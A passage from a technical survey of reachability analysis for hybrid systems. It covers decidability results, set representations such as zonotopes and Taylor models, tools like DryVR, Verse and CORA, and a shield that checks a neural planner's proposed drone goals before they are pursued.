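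The filter then lets an ordinary controller act freely until its next jump would make the clearance negative or its motion has reduced the clearance to zero. At that point the filter substitutes the safest available jump or input. In one simulation, a jumping robot has to cross obstacles taller than its half-metre legs. One controller pushes it straight ahead and another makes it hop too low. With the filter, the robot clears the obstacles under both controllers, and each query takes 0.16 milliseconds on average.

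In a second simulation, a spacecraft is near a satellite surrounded by obstacles. The spacecraft's thrusters fire for 60 seconds and then need 300 seconds to cool down. Whether it can avoid a collision depends on how much of the cooldown remains, and Borquez and colleagues include a timer in the state.

The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the jumping robot's four variables need 100 million points for each mode, and the nine continuous variables of Potok's drone would need 10¹⁸. The theorem that the filter keeps the system safe assumes exact clearances, but clearances computed on a grid are approximate and may be too high.

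A safe choice exists at every state outside the unavoidable set, but a neural network may not make it. To check an unfiltered planner, the analysis has to include the runs that follow from every goal the network might set, which requires forward sets or backward sets of the "some run" kind.

### Bounded time and bounded jumps

An execution can make infinitely many jumps in a bounded time, as in Johansson's classic example of a bouncing ball. If the first bounce lasts 1 second and each later bounce lasts half as long as the one before, the ball makes infinitely many bounces in 2 seconds. No finite execution continues past 2 seconds, so the reachable set for 3 seconds contains no states from the last second, when a real ball would be at rest on the floor.

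Potok's automaton has similar gaps. The shield can reject any number of proposals in zero time. The definition also allows the planner to propose the cell that the drone has just reached. The drone is already in that cell's guard, so another planner transition follows immediately. In either case, the jumps can continue forever without time advancing, so no later state is reachable and the model may count as safe only because time has stopped.

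Limiting the number of jumps instead of the duration cuts off different runs at different times. With a limit of three jumps, the analysis continues into the second flight of the drone's execution above. If the shield also rejects the second proposal, the third jump ends at 12 seconds with no goal set, and the analysis stops there.

### Why exact sets are out of reach in general

The point in the plane was easy to analyze because its differential equation has a simple solution and its goal stayed fixed. Alur and colleagues showed that no algorithm can decide reachability for all hybrid automata. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues then identified much more precisely which classes of hybrid automata have decidable reachability, in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998, first presented in 1995).

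In a rectangular automaton, each variable's rate of change lies in an interval that depends only on the mode. For example, the water in a tank might fall at between 2 and 4 centimetres per second or rise at between 1 and 3, depending on a valve. Guards are also intervals, so the automaton never compares one variable with another. A rectangular automaton is initialized if each variable gets a new value every time its interval of rates changes. Reachability is decidable for initialized automata. The proof translates an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, for which a reachability algorithm already existed.

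Without the requirement of new values, reachability becomes undecidable, even for a timed automaton with a single added stopwatch, a variable that either runs at rate 1 or stands still. The proof uses two-counter machines, programs whose entire memory consists of two whole numbers. Their instructions can add 1 to a counter, or test whether it is zero and subtract 1 if it is not. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually halts. Henzinger and colleagues show how to build, for any such program, an automaton that reaches a certain state if and only if the program halts, so an algorithm for reachability would solve the halting problem.

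A robot with a planner falls outside this boundary. When the planner changes the goal, the robot's velocity changes but its position carries over, so the system is not an initialized automaton. The drone and the point in the plane are not even rectangular automata, because their rates depend on the state.

Mitra concludes in the lecture slides *Reachability analysis* that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for rectangular automata. This is true of the class as a whole, but a particular automaton may still be easy to verify. A method may also answer "safe" or "unsafe" for most systems that engineers care about, if it is allowed to run forever or give up on the rest.

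Henzinger and colleagues describe a method that starts with the initial states and, in each round, adds every state that one jump or one stretch of continuous motion can reach. For rectangular automata, a computer can carry out each round exactly, using finite unions of boxes. If an unsafe state is reachable, the method finds it after finitely many rounds. If not, the method stops only if some round adds nothing new, and for some safe automata in this class that never happens.

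### What a time limit repairs

Since a robot's mission usually has a time limit, one might hope that the difficulty lies only in the distant future. Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011), in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, show that this is true for some classes and false for others:

| Class of automata | No time limit | Time limit T |
|---|---|---|
| Initialized rectangular | decidable | decidable |
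| Rectangular, no variable ever decreases | undecidable | decidable |
| Rectangular | undecidable | undecidable |
| Linear, which may compare variables | undecidable | undecidable |

The time limit makes a difference in the second row, which includes automata with stopwatches. The proof replaces any run within the time limit with one that has a bounded number of jumps and ends in the same state. It first transforms the automaton so that every test for an exact value has the form x = 1 and is followed by a reset of x to 0. If no rate exceeds r, a variable needs at least 1/r time units to get from 0 to 1, so each variable can pass the test at most rT times within the time limit T.

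Jumps without such a test can be arbitrarily frequent, but the proof merges them. If a run goes round the same loop of modes twice, a shorter run can go round once and stay in each mode for the combined time. The variables end up with the same values, and they stay within their limits on the way because a variable that never decreases is largest at the end. Brihaye and colleagues apply this to short slices of time, separately between the first and last resets of the variables. For an automaton with 2 variables, 5 modes and 6 kinds of jump, their bound is 3,229 jumps per slice. A computer can then express the question as a finite formula of linear arithmetic and decide it. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete, according to *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2012), so in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the automaton.

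If variables can both rise and fall, a hybrid automaton can simulate a two-counter machine within one second. The automaton in the proof performs the first step of the program in 3/4 of a second, the next in 3/16, the next in 3/64, and so on. After i steps, it stores a counter with value v as (1/4)^(i+v). To leave a counter unchanged during a step, it divides the stored number by 4, and to add 1 to the counter, it divides by 16. Smaller numbers take less time to divide, so each step is shorter than the last, and even an endless computation takes at most one second.

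A robot's position can both increase and decrease, so a time limit alone does not make reachability decidable. The undecidability proof, however, relies on a construction that needs unlimited precision and ever faster switching, which no physical machine could carry out. A designer can rule out such switching by requiring a minimum time between jumps. In Potok's model, the environment transitions already meet this requirement, but the planner and re-plan transitions do not. With a minimum of 0.1 seconds between all jumps, a 60-second mission has at most about 600 jumps, and reachability for rectangular automata can again be written as a finite formula. This is still not enough for the drone's nonlinear equations, which generally have no exact solution that a computer could put into such a formula. Practical tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set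 and may contain more.

### From one lap to any number of laps

A proof for the first T seconds does not cover later times, but sometimes the reachable sets begin to repeat. In Henzinger's thermostat, the heater comes on at some temperature between 18 and 19 degrees, goes off between 21 and 22, and next comes on between 18 and 19 again. The second cycle starts from the same set of states as the first, so neither it nor any later cycle can reach anything new. The set of reachable states is then at a fixed point, and an analysis of the first 4.4 units of time covers every cycle.

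With over-approximations, it is enough for a later set to lie inside an earlier set S to cover all later time. If the computed sets cover everything that can happen from S until all the runs are back inside S, they also cover the next round and, by induction, every round after that. The argument requires the computation to follow all the states in S, including any that the real system cannot reach.

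A reachability computation can fail to reach a fixed point for trivial reasons. Henzinger and colleagues give an example of a timed automaton with a clock that never stops. Each round adds larger clock readings, so the computation never ends, even though reachability is decidable for timed automata. Treating all readings above the largest number in the guards as equal fixes this. Potok's full automaton has a similar problem, since a network that keeps learning may never have the same weights twice. The smaller model without the planner avoids it. The filter of Borquez and colleagues also relies on a kind of fixed point. It uses clearances that have stopped changing as the time horizon grows, and for some systems they may never stop changing.

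*Safety and Progress Proofs of a Reactive Autonomous Racing Algorithm*, by Karimi, Goyal and Duggirala, uses a fixed point to show that a car can drive round a track indefinitely without hitting the walls. The planner is a short geometric program with no memory and no map. It takes the distances measured by a laser scanner and computes the line midway between the nearest walls. Its target is the point on this line at a fixed look-ahead distance ℓ from the rear axle, so the target moves with the car. The controller steers along a circular arc towards the target.

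The first part of the proof shows that the car finds the same middle line near itself as it would with a full map. This requires that the scanner reach far enough and that no wall hide another that matters. To ensure the second condition, the scanner must stay at least a distance D from every wall, where D² ≥ (L + ℓ)² − m²/4. Here L is the distance from the scanner to the rear axle and m is the smallest width of the track. With L = 0.3 metres, ℓ = 1 metre and m = 2.4 metres, D must be at least 0.5 metres. The reachable set therefore has to keep this distance from the walls, which is a stronger requirement than not touching them.

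For the second part, Karimi and colleagues build a hybrid automaton with one mode for each straight piece of the middle line. Let y be the car's sideways distance from the current piece, θ the angle between its heading and the piece, and v its speed. The steering rule gives

θ′ = (2v/ℓ²)(−√(ℓ² − y²) sin θ − y cos θ).

When the target moves on to the next piece, a jump changes the coordinates so that y and θ refer to that piece. The exact guard is an arc of a circle, which is awkward to compute with, so Karimi and colleagues enlarge it to a region with straight sides and allow the jump anywhere inside. The enlarged automaton has all the runs of the original and some extra ones, so proving it safe also proves the original safe.

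On the first of five tracks, the car starts within 0.3 of a reference point in each coordinate and within 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, of a reference heading. The computed reachable set reaches a fixed point in the third mode of the second lap, where it lies inside the set from the first lap. None of the sets overlaps a wall, so the car avoids the walls for any number of laps. The analysis tool CORA takes about a minute per track.

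Karimi and colleagues also take the fixed point as evidence of progress, meaning that the car completes its laps. A fixed point alone would not establish this, because a parked car also has one. The sets, which cover every run, must also pass through all the modes with no run left behind.

The equation for θ′ leaves out the limit on the steering angle, the kind of limit that caused Alice's trouble, but this may not matter here. The controller requests an angle whose tangent is at most 2L/ℓ, where L now stands for the wheelbase and ℓ is the look-ahead distance. With a look-ahead distance of at least three wheelbases, the requested angle never exceeds the small test car's steering limit of about 34 degrees. The car also completed laps on two real courses, one of them an office with chairs and tables, where its sensors were noisier than in the model.

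When Karimi and colleagues allowed the car to start anywhere in a larger box, 1.4 on each side, CORA could not complete the calculation. They proved the whole box safe by writing a program that divides the box until it finds a part with a fixed point, in this case a box 0.4 on each side. The program then analyses the remaining parts one by one and stops each calculation as soon as the reachable set falls inside those already computed.

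Two other tools, Flow* and C2E2, produced sets too large to be useful on these tracks. CORA had the same problem on tracks with turns of more than 90 degrees, where even a small starting set grew too large to prove safety. The car may well take such turns without touching a wall, but an over-approximation that overlaps the wall doesn't show whether the car can hit it.

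## Computing sets that contain every reachable state

An over-approximation contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones, so if it contains no unsafe state, the modeled system is safe. If it does contain one, either some run reaches that state or the state is unreachable and the warning is a false alarm. Jiang (2023), in *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems*, calls such methods sound but incomplete, meaning that a "safe" verdict is always right about the model but some safe systems never get one. No sound method can both always finish and never raise a false alarm, because it would then decide reachability, which is impossible for hybrid automata in general.

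In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan analysed two settings of an automatic insulin infusion controller. For one setting, the computed sets prove that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For the other, the sets are too large to prove this. The patient may be in danger or the sets may be too loose, and the analysis provides no concrete run to show which.

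The point that flies past the obstacle towards the goal (4, 2) can also cause a false alarm. Suppose it starts exactly at (0, 0), from where it clears the obstacle, and an analysis covers each quarter of a second with one box. Between 0.5 and 0.75 seconds, the point travels from (1.57, 0.79) to (2.11, 1.06). The box with these two corners overlaps the top of the obstacle, at a height of 0.8, by about a centimetre. If each box covers only 0.05 seconds, none touches the obstacle, and the analysis proves the flight safe.

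### Flow, then jump

Most tools build the over-approximation in short time steps of length δ. They start with the set of initial states and its mode, and proceed as follows:

1. Flow: compute a set that contains every state the system can reach from the current set during the next δ seconds, if it stays in the current mode.
2. Guards: intersect this set with the guard of each transition that leaves the mode.
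3. Reset: apply the transition's reset to each intersection that isn't empty.
4. Branch: start a new branch from each result, in the new mode. The old branch continues too, unless every state in it has to jump.
5. Check: compare all the new sets with the unsafe set.
6. Repeat this for every branch until the time limit T.

The method is sound as long as every operation returns a set that contains all the true results, because errors can then only make the sets larger.

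The branches form a tree that includes even rare transitions. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small automaton with four modes 5,000 times from random starting states, and only 6 runs reached one particular mode. A set-based analysis explores that mode as soon as a computed set touches the guard for entering it. In an example by Li and colleagues, two drones fly on three stacked tracks, and each switches tracks if the other comes too close. A simulation from one starting state produced two branches, in which only one drone switched. Computing the reachable sets produced four branches, because both drones may switch, and one of the four violates the safety requirement.

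The tree can become very large when the planner is a neural network that might choose any goal. If the analysis allows all sixteen goals of Potok's fire-fighting drone at every arrival, five arrivals produce 16⁵ branches, or about a million.

The flow step is easiest for a linear equation x′ = Ax. Multiplying a state by the matrix e^(δA) gives the state δ seconds later, and the same works for a whole set. To cover the time in between, a tool can take the convex hull of the starting and ending sets, which is the smallest convex set containing both, and widen it by a margin, because trajectories may curve out of the hull. Jiang gives the margin as (e^(δ‖A‖) − 1 − δ‖A‖)‖x‖, where ‖A‖ is the size of the matrix and ‖x‖ is the size of the largest starting state. For a point that circles the origin at a distance of 1 and a rate of one radian per second, the formula gives a margin of 0.0052 for a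 step of 0.1 seconds, although the arc bulges only 0.0013 beyond the straight line between its ends. Halving the step divides both numbers by about four.

Each later set follows from the one before:

Sₖ = e^(δA) Sₖ₋₁ ⊕ V.

Here V contains everything that disturbances such as wind can add during one step, and ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other.

No single matrix does this for the nonlinear equations of a drone. Tools either replace the equations near the current set with linear ones and add a bound on the error, or approximate the solution with a polynomial. According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, reachability methods can analyse linear systems with more than a billion variables, but nonlinear systems with only tens.

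### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

A computer needs a finite description of each set, and the choice of description determines where errors arise. Three common ones are:

| Description | What the computer stores | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | an interval for each variable | the range of each variable | all relations between variables |
| Zonotope | a centre c and vectors g₁, …, gₚ | linear relations between variables | curved shapes, and exactness at guards |
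| Taylor model | a polynomial and a small interval for each variable | curved dependence on the initial state and time | whatever goes into the interval, and exactness at guards |

A zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ is the set of all points c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ in which every coefficient αᵢ lies between −1 and 1. To apply a matrix to a zonotope, the computer multiplies the centre and each generator by the matrix, which introduces no error. To add two zonotopes, it adds their centres and joins their lists of generators.

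A Taylor model describes a quantity as a polynomial plus an error that lies in a known interval. Suppose x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the computer needs the range of x − sin x. With intervals alone, sin x is between −0.48 and 0.48, so the computed range of the difference is −0.98 to 0.98. A Taylor model stores sin x as x plus an error of at most 0.021. The two x terms cancel, which leaves a range from −0.021 to 0.021. In reachability analysis, the polynomial's variables are the initial state and time, so the computer can account for two quantities depending on the same initial state.

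Losing the relations between variables can make a box too large even when nothing in the system is growing. Suppose a point circles the origin, with x′ = −y and y′ = x, and starts anywhere in the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. After an eighth of a turn, the square has become a diamond whose corners are 1.41 from the origin. The smallest box around it extends from −1.41 to 1.41 in each coordinate and has twice the area. If the next step starts from this box, the computation also follows the box's corners, which no run reaches, and the new box is wider by another factor of 1.41. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

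This is the wrapping effect. Jiang points out that smaller time steps do not remove the error due to rotation, and here they make it worse. A step of angle θ, up to 90 degrees, widens the box by a factor of cos θ + sin θ:

| Angle per step | Steps per turn | Growth in width after one turn |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 8 | 16 |
| 10° | 36 | 199 |
| 1° | 360 | 480 |

As the steps shrink further, the growth approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

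A zonotope avoids the wrapping effect. The square has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a 45-degree rotation turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which describe the diamond exactly. However, every step with a disturbance adds generators. If the wind adds two per step, the zonotope has about 2,000 after 1,000 steps. Tools therefore replace it from time to time with a simpler zonotope that contains it. This brings back the wrapping effect, because the next step also transforms the extra states in the simpler zonotope.

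Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, describe a way round this for linear systems. The computer keeps the moving initial set Zₖ separate from the accumulated disturbances Yₖ:

Zₖ = e^(δA) Zₖ₋₁, Vₖ = e^(δA) Vₖ₋₁, Yₖ = Yₖ₋₁ ⊕ Vₖ₋₁.

The set at step k is Zₖ ⊕ Yₖ. The matrix now acts only on Z and V, which never gain generators. Simplifying Y still adds some excess, but no later step rotates or stretches it.

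### The error at a guard

Jumps also cause errors. Suppose that a car's speed is between 10 and 12 metres per second, and that it has travelled 0 metres if its speed is 10, 10 metres if it is 11, and 20 metres if it is 12. A transition becomes enabled at 10 metres, so the car can take it only if its speed is between 11 and 12. A box stores the ranges of position and speed independently, so cutting off the positions below 10 metres still leaves speeds from 10 to 12. The new branch therefore includes states with speeds below 11 that the car cannot reach, and the analysis has to follow them from then on.

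A zonotope would store the relation between position and speed, but every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. A guard may cut a triangular corner off the diamond, and a triangle has no such symmetry, so the tool has to enclose it in a larger zonotope. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010), in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, note that in general there is no best enclosing zonotope.

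A set usually takes several time steps to cross a guard, so several of the computed sets overlap it. Following each overlap separately is accurate but requires a lot of computation. If five consecutive sets touch the guard at every crossing, one branch becomes 625 after four crossings. Most tools merge some or all of the overlaps into one set. This limits the number of branches, but the merged set may include states that combine the position of an early arrival with the speed of a late one. Even for very simple linear dynamics, the exact set of states at the guard is often far from convex, according to *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024), so a convex enclosure may be much too large.

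More elaborate descriptions reduce the error. In a constrained zonotope, the coefficients must also satisfy linear equations, which makes intersections exact. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) adds coefficients that can take only two values, so one set can describe many separate pieces. It represents the reachable sets of certain discrete-time hybrid automata exactly, but a flying drone moves in continuous time. These descriptions also grow during the analysis. Chen and Sankaranarayanan conclude that no known description supports all the necessary operations efficiently.

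A guard often involves only a few variables, which can also be used to reduce computation. In *Scalable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Potomkin (2024) first computes just those variables, then computes the others only for time steps in which the set touches the guard. A drone's guard, for instance, is a box of positions, so its speed and orientation would not need to be computed until the set touches the box. Potomkin used this method to analyse a linear hybrid system with 1,024 variables.

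### Reach tubes from simulations

All of these calculations need the differential equations. Engineers often have only a simulator, for example a car model made up of block diagrams, lookup tables and hundreds of parameters. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, present a tool for this case, called DryVR. It simulates one trajectory from the middle of the starting set and widens it into a reach tube that should contain all the others. The width depends on a bound on how fast nearby trajectories separate:

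|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≤ |x₁(0) − x₂(0)| · K e^(γt).

Here x₁ and x₂ are any two trajectories in the same mode, and K and γ are constants. If γ is negative, the trajectories approach each other.

The point in the plane has K = 1 and γ = −1, because the distance between any two trajectories shrinks by the factor e⁻ᵗ. Suppose the point may again start anywhere in its original box, which is 0.4 wide, and flies to (4, 2). After 0.6 seconds, the trajectory from the centre of the box is at (1.80, 0.90), and the tube extends 0.11 to each side. The tube's lower edge is at height 0.79, just inside the obstacle. A single simulation with the correct bound therefore reveals the collision that the simulation alone would miss.

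The constants have to come from somewhere, however, and DryVR learns them from further simulations. For each pair of simulated trajectories, it computes how much their distance has grown or shrunk by each recorded time. Taking logarithms turns the bound into

ln(|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| / |x₁(0) − x₂(0)|) ≤ γt + ln K.

On a graph of the measurements against time, this condition means that a straight line with slope γ lies above all the points. DryVR finds such a line by linear programming and keeps it low at the end of the period, because a higher line would make the tube wider than necessary.

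The line lies above all the measured points, but other trajectories may separate faster. If DryVR had learned γ = −2 for the point in the plane, the tube would have passed above the obstacle and DryVR would have returned "safe". Fan and colleagues prove that their verification algorithm is sound if the learned bounds are correct, and their Proposition 3.1 gives statistical support for that condition. It shows that (1/ε) ln(1/p) random samples are enough for the line to fail in less than a fraction ε of all cases, with probability at least 1 − p. For a failure rate below 1 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, 691 samples are enough.

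The proof has a gap because it takes the line as fixed before sampling, but the algorithm fits the line to the samples. For a line with two adjustable constants, the standard correction raises the number of samples required from 691 to about 920. The proof also requires independent samples, whereas DryVR takes hundreds or thousands of time points from each of ten or twenty trajectories. Even a correct version of the proposition would allow the bound to fail in some cases, possibly those closest to the obstacle.

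Fan and colleagues tested the learned bounds against 1,000 new simulations per mode. Bounds learned from more than 10 trajectories held at 96 per cent of the test points, and those learned from more than 20 held at over 99.9 per cent. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) likewise reports nearly complete correctness from a few dozen trajectories in typical car models. But these percentages are measured over individual points, and the analysis can miss a collision if even one trajectory briefly leaves the tube.

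DryVR deals with false alarms by refining its sets. If the tube avoids the unsafe set, DryVR returns "safe". If part of the tube lies entirely inside the unsafe set, it returns "unsafe". If they merely overlap, it divides the starting set or the intervals of possible switching times and tries again. In one scenario, a car overtakes another that starts about 15 units ahead. DryVR proved this safe after four rounds of refinement, which took 208 seconds on a laptop. When the other car started only about 5 units ahead, DryVR found a collision.

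### Measurements with Verse

The Verse framework builds its tree with the flow-then-jump method and stores every set as boxes. It can use different programs for the flow step, and most of its experiments use DryVR. A "safe" verdict from those experiments therefore depends on the bounds DryVR learned, although Li and colleagues describe the analysis as sound without repeating this condition.

In the largest example, seven cars drive on a road with five lanes, and Verse explored 37 combinations of modes in 90 seconds on an ordinary laptop. Verse creates a combination only when some branch reaches it. In a lane-change scenario with two cars, it visited 5 combinations and took 5.6 seconds. JuliaReach took 241 seconds on the same scenario and needed the complete automaton in advance, with 11,025 modes and 122,580 transitions.

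Sensor noise, which widens the guards, also makes the sets larger. With three cars on straight lanes, an error of up to half a metre enlarged the reach tube of the car that changes lane and increased the running time from 6.2 to 7.8 seconds. On a curved road, the time fell from 9.2 to 3.5 seconds, but only because the scenario is unsafe and Verse stops at the first violation. It had explored four combinations of modes by that point with exact sensors, but only one with noisy sensors.

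Loose sets can also make the analysis follow branches that the system can't take. On a road network with three cars, Verse explored 7 combinations of modes with DryVR. With NeuReach, which trains a neural network to predict the reachable sets, it explored 49 because the looser sets touched more guards. The running time rose from 41 seconds to 33 minutes, including training.

Li and colleagues also compared Verse with JuliaReach and CORA on six standard problems. They add up the side lengths of the smallest box around the final set and divide by the same sum for the initial set, so a lower number means a tighter result when the tools analyse the same problem:

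| Problem | Jumps? | Verse | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station, 273 variables | no | 1.52 (10.8 s) | 0.65 (23.7 s) | 0.83 (42.1 s) |
| Coupled oscillators | no | 1.08 (0.6 s) | 0.50 (297 s) | 1.01 (8.4 s) |
| Enzyme model | no | 0.03 (0.9 s) | 0.10 (154 s) | 0.05 (13.4 s) |
| Gearbox | yes | 1,915 (10.6 s) | 17.6 (2.3 s) | 2.18 (9.7 s) |
| Predator and prey | yes | 15.1 (5.1 s) | 19.4 (17.5 s) | 1.14 (3.5 s) |
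| Spacecraft rendezvous | yes | 1.36 (36.1 s) | 1.43 (21.0 s) | 1.10 (117 s) |

Verse is much faster on the oscillators and the enzyme model, but the speeds aren't directly comparable because Verse relies on a learned bound, while CORA and JuliaReach compute their sets from the equations. Verse's final set on the oscillators is also the largest of the three, although the article's caption describes Verse as more precise there.

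The gearbox is the extreme case. Its parts collide repeatedly, and each impact is a jump. Li and colleagues attribute the factor of 1,915 to the way Verse encloses the overlap with the guard in a new box at every impact, which multiplies the errors. CORA and JuliaReach instead use zonotopes and Taylor models, which preserve relations between the variables.

The same weakness appears in a line of braking cars. Each car brakes when one ahead is within 18 metres, and the safety requirement is a gap of at least 1 metre. The true smallest gap is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres. These are the gaps that the two tools could guarantee:

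| Cars | Verse | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.13 m (1.8 s) | 11.88 m (78 s) |
| 3 | 7.70 m (6.2 s) | 11.90 m (243 s) |
| 4 | 4.26 m (21.5 s) | 11.97 m (447 s) |

In Verse, the uncertainty about when one car brakes carries over to the car behind it. Each additional car reduces the guaranteed gap by about 3.4 metres. At this rate, a fifth car would reduce it to about 0.8 metres, and Verse would raise a false alarm about a platoon that never comes close to a collision. JuliaReach's guaranteed minimum of 11.9 metres would be too high if some runs really have a gap of 11.5 metres, because a guaranteed minimum can't be higher than the smallest gap that occurs. Li and colleagues do not say whether the range describes different runs or different platoons.

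### One jump for every control sample

Another experiment by Li and colleagues isolates the error that comes from the jumps, which the gearbox comparison cannot do because its tools use different algorithms. A digital controller measures a position x every 0.01 seconds and holds its output constant between measurements. The equations are x′ = v and v′ = −4(xₛ − 1) − v, where xₛ is the latest measurement. The position starts between 0 and 0.05, the velocity starts at 0, and the analysis covers one second.

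There are two ways to model this controller. Its measurements can be part of the flow, in which case the simulator updates xₛ internally and the automaton never jumps. Alternatively, a clock can trigger a transition for every measurement. Li and colleagues tried both, first with a controller whose output varies smoothly and then with one that rounds its output to multiples of 0.05:

| Model | Smooth output | Rounded output |
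|---|---|---|
| Measurements inside the flow | 1.21 (0.65 s) | 3.46 (0.62 s) |
| One transition per measurement | 105.02 (10.3 s) | 127.55 (10.0 s) |

The numbers again give the size of the final set relative to the initial one. The machine and the tool are the same throughout, but the transitions make the final set 87 times larger. Verse took 124 transitions, so an average error of less than 4 per cent per transition is enough to produce this factor. For a robot with a planner, it is therefore better to keep the low-level controller's measurements inside the flow and reserve jumps for the planner and the environment, which act far less often.

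Because the controller rounds its output, no constants K and γ satisfy the learned bound for every pair of starting positions. Two positions can be arbitrarily close together and still lie on either side of a rounding threshold. The controller then gives them outputs that differ by 0.05, and they move apart by a fixed amount, however small their initial distance. The tube may still contain all the runs, because it only has to be wide enough for distances from the central trajectory, but DryVR's soundness theorem no longer applies. Modelling the controller's abrupt switches inside the flow gives much smaller sets than modelling them as jumps, but without the soundness guarantee.

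## Checking a goal before the agent pursues it

The shield does not need to analyse the network that chooses the drone's goals. An approved goal stays fixed until the drone arrives. During the flight, only the low-level controller moves the drone, and only environment transitions change the map. If an untrained network and a well-trained one pick the same cell in the same situation, the drone makes the same flight.

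The shield can therefore check one flight at a time. Potok defines GoalReach(Q₀, g) as the set of states that the system, starting in Q₀ with goal g, can pass through up to the first planner transition. The goal is safe if this set contains no unsafe state.

Reachability tools need a time limit, but flights from different starting points take different times. For the point in the plane with the goal (4, 0), the first runs arrive after 4.33 seconds and the last after 4.43, so following all the runs for 4.43 seconds covers GoalReach. Potok uses the same idea, choosing a time T by which every run has arrived and computing the set of states reachable within T. Taken literally, that set also contains the next flight of any run that arrives early, and that flight depends on the planner. The tool should therefore ignore planner transitions and follow the equation for g until T. This adds some states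 after arrival, which may cause a false alarm but cannot make the tool miss a collision.

Potok states that a suitable T exists if the set of starting states is compact, which here means closed and bounded. The usual argument is that if one run gets properly inside the guard by a certain time, so do all runs that start in some neighbourhood of its starting point. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover a compact set, and the latest of their times serves as T.

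Even if every run from a compact set of starting states reaches the guard, there may be no time T by which all of them have arrived, because some runs may only touch the guard's edge. Suppose a machine's heading θ changes at the rate θ′ = 1 − cos θ, and the guard contains the headings from −0.1 to 0 radians. A machine that starts at 0 is already at the guard's edge and stays there. One that starts at 0.01 radians has to turn almost all the way round, which takes 220 seconds, and from 0.001 radians it takes about 2,020. Every run from the compact set of headings from 0 to 1 reaches the guard and stays in it, but the arrival time grows without limit as the starting heading approaches 0 from above. A single T does exist for all runs if every run has to enter the guard's interior.

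### The algorithm for one goal

Potok's Algorithm 1 takes the observed agent state, the map and the proposed goal, and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect every agent state that matches the observation.
2. Combine these states with the map, the proposed goal and an arbitrary planner to form Q₀. The planner is only a placeholder, since GoalReach does not depend on it.
3. Compute an over-approximation of GoalReach(Q₀, g).
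4. Return "safe" if it contains no unsafe state, and "unsafe" otherwise.

The agent and the environment do not affect each other until the agent arrives, so the shield can compute the agent's reach tube and the future maps separately, then compare them at each time step.

For the point in the plane, the algorithm approves the goal (4, 0) if the computed sets are tight enough, and it rejects (4, 2). It rejects (4, 2) even if the point is at the centre of its starting box, from which the flight is safe, because the observation does not distinguish the centre from the dangerous corner.

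### Storing tubes and moving them

Computing a reach tube for every proposal would be slow, so Potok describes a version that computes the tubes in advance. Every flight of the drone starts in the guard of some cell, because a planner transition happens there and re-plan transitions do not move the drone. One tube from each guard to each goal is therefore enough, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 tubes for a map of sixteen cells. During the mission, the shield looks up the tube and compares it with the map.

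Many of these tubes have the same shape. If the drone's equations depend on its position only through its distance and direction from the goal, the tube for a flight two cells to the right has the same shape everywhere on the map. A four-by-four map has only 7 × 7 = 49 different displacements, including staying put. A ten-by-ten map has 361, compared with 10,000 pairs of cells.

Potok announces a method for reusing tubes in this way but does not develop it. *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations* (Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues, 2019) supplies the theory. For the point in the plane, adding the same vector c to the position x and the goal g leaves x′ = g − x unchanged. Adding c to every set in a tube therefore gives a valid tube for the shifted start and goal. Rotations and other transformations that map solutions of the equation to solutions can be used in the same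 way. The obstacles do not move with the tube, so the shield still has to check each shifted tube against the map.

The tool that Sibai and colleagues built, CacheReach, moves every flight into common coordinates, with the destination at the origin and the planned path along an axis. It divides the possible starting states into small cells and stores one tube per cell. Using whole cells can enlarge the starting set and cause false alarms, but it cannot make an unsafe flight look safe. With DryVR computing the tubes, the running times in minutes were:

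| Model | Agents | Without stored tubes | With stored tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3 variables | 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Linear, 3 variables | 3 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Aircraft, 4 variables | 1 | 3.71 | 3.42 |
| Aircraft, 4 variables | 3 | 15.47 | 10.59 |

The benefit depends on how often similar flights recur. With three agents, the tool could reuse about three quarters of the tubes for the linear model but only a quarter for the aircraft, which followed random paths. A drone that always flies between identical boxes on a grid should have a reuse rate closer to the linear model's.

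Sibai and colleagues also use symmetry to cover unlimited time. In their example, an aircraft follows an endless S-shaped path and moves on to the next waypoint only when its position, heading and speed are within set limits. Each segment has an obstacle in the same relative position. They conclude that checking one segment is enough for the whole path, but this path needs at least one check for each turn direction, because the aircraft enters some segments from a left turn and others from a right turn, and these are different starting conditions.

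### A theorem for any planner

Potok's Theorem 1 states that if the shield uses Algorithm 1 and approves the goal of every initial state, no execution of the automaton enters the unsafe set. The proof is by induction over the planner transitions:

- Before the first planner transition, every state lies in the set that the shield checked for the initial goal.
- Suppose that the execution has been safe up to some planner transition. If the shield approves the next goal, the set it has just checked covers everything up to the next planner transition.
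- If the shield rejects the goal, re-plan transitions follow. They change neither the agent nor the environment, so nothing new can go wrong until the shield approves a goal, and then the previous step applies.

Each check covers only one flight, but together they cover missions of any length.

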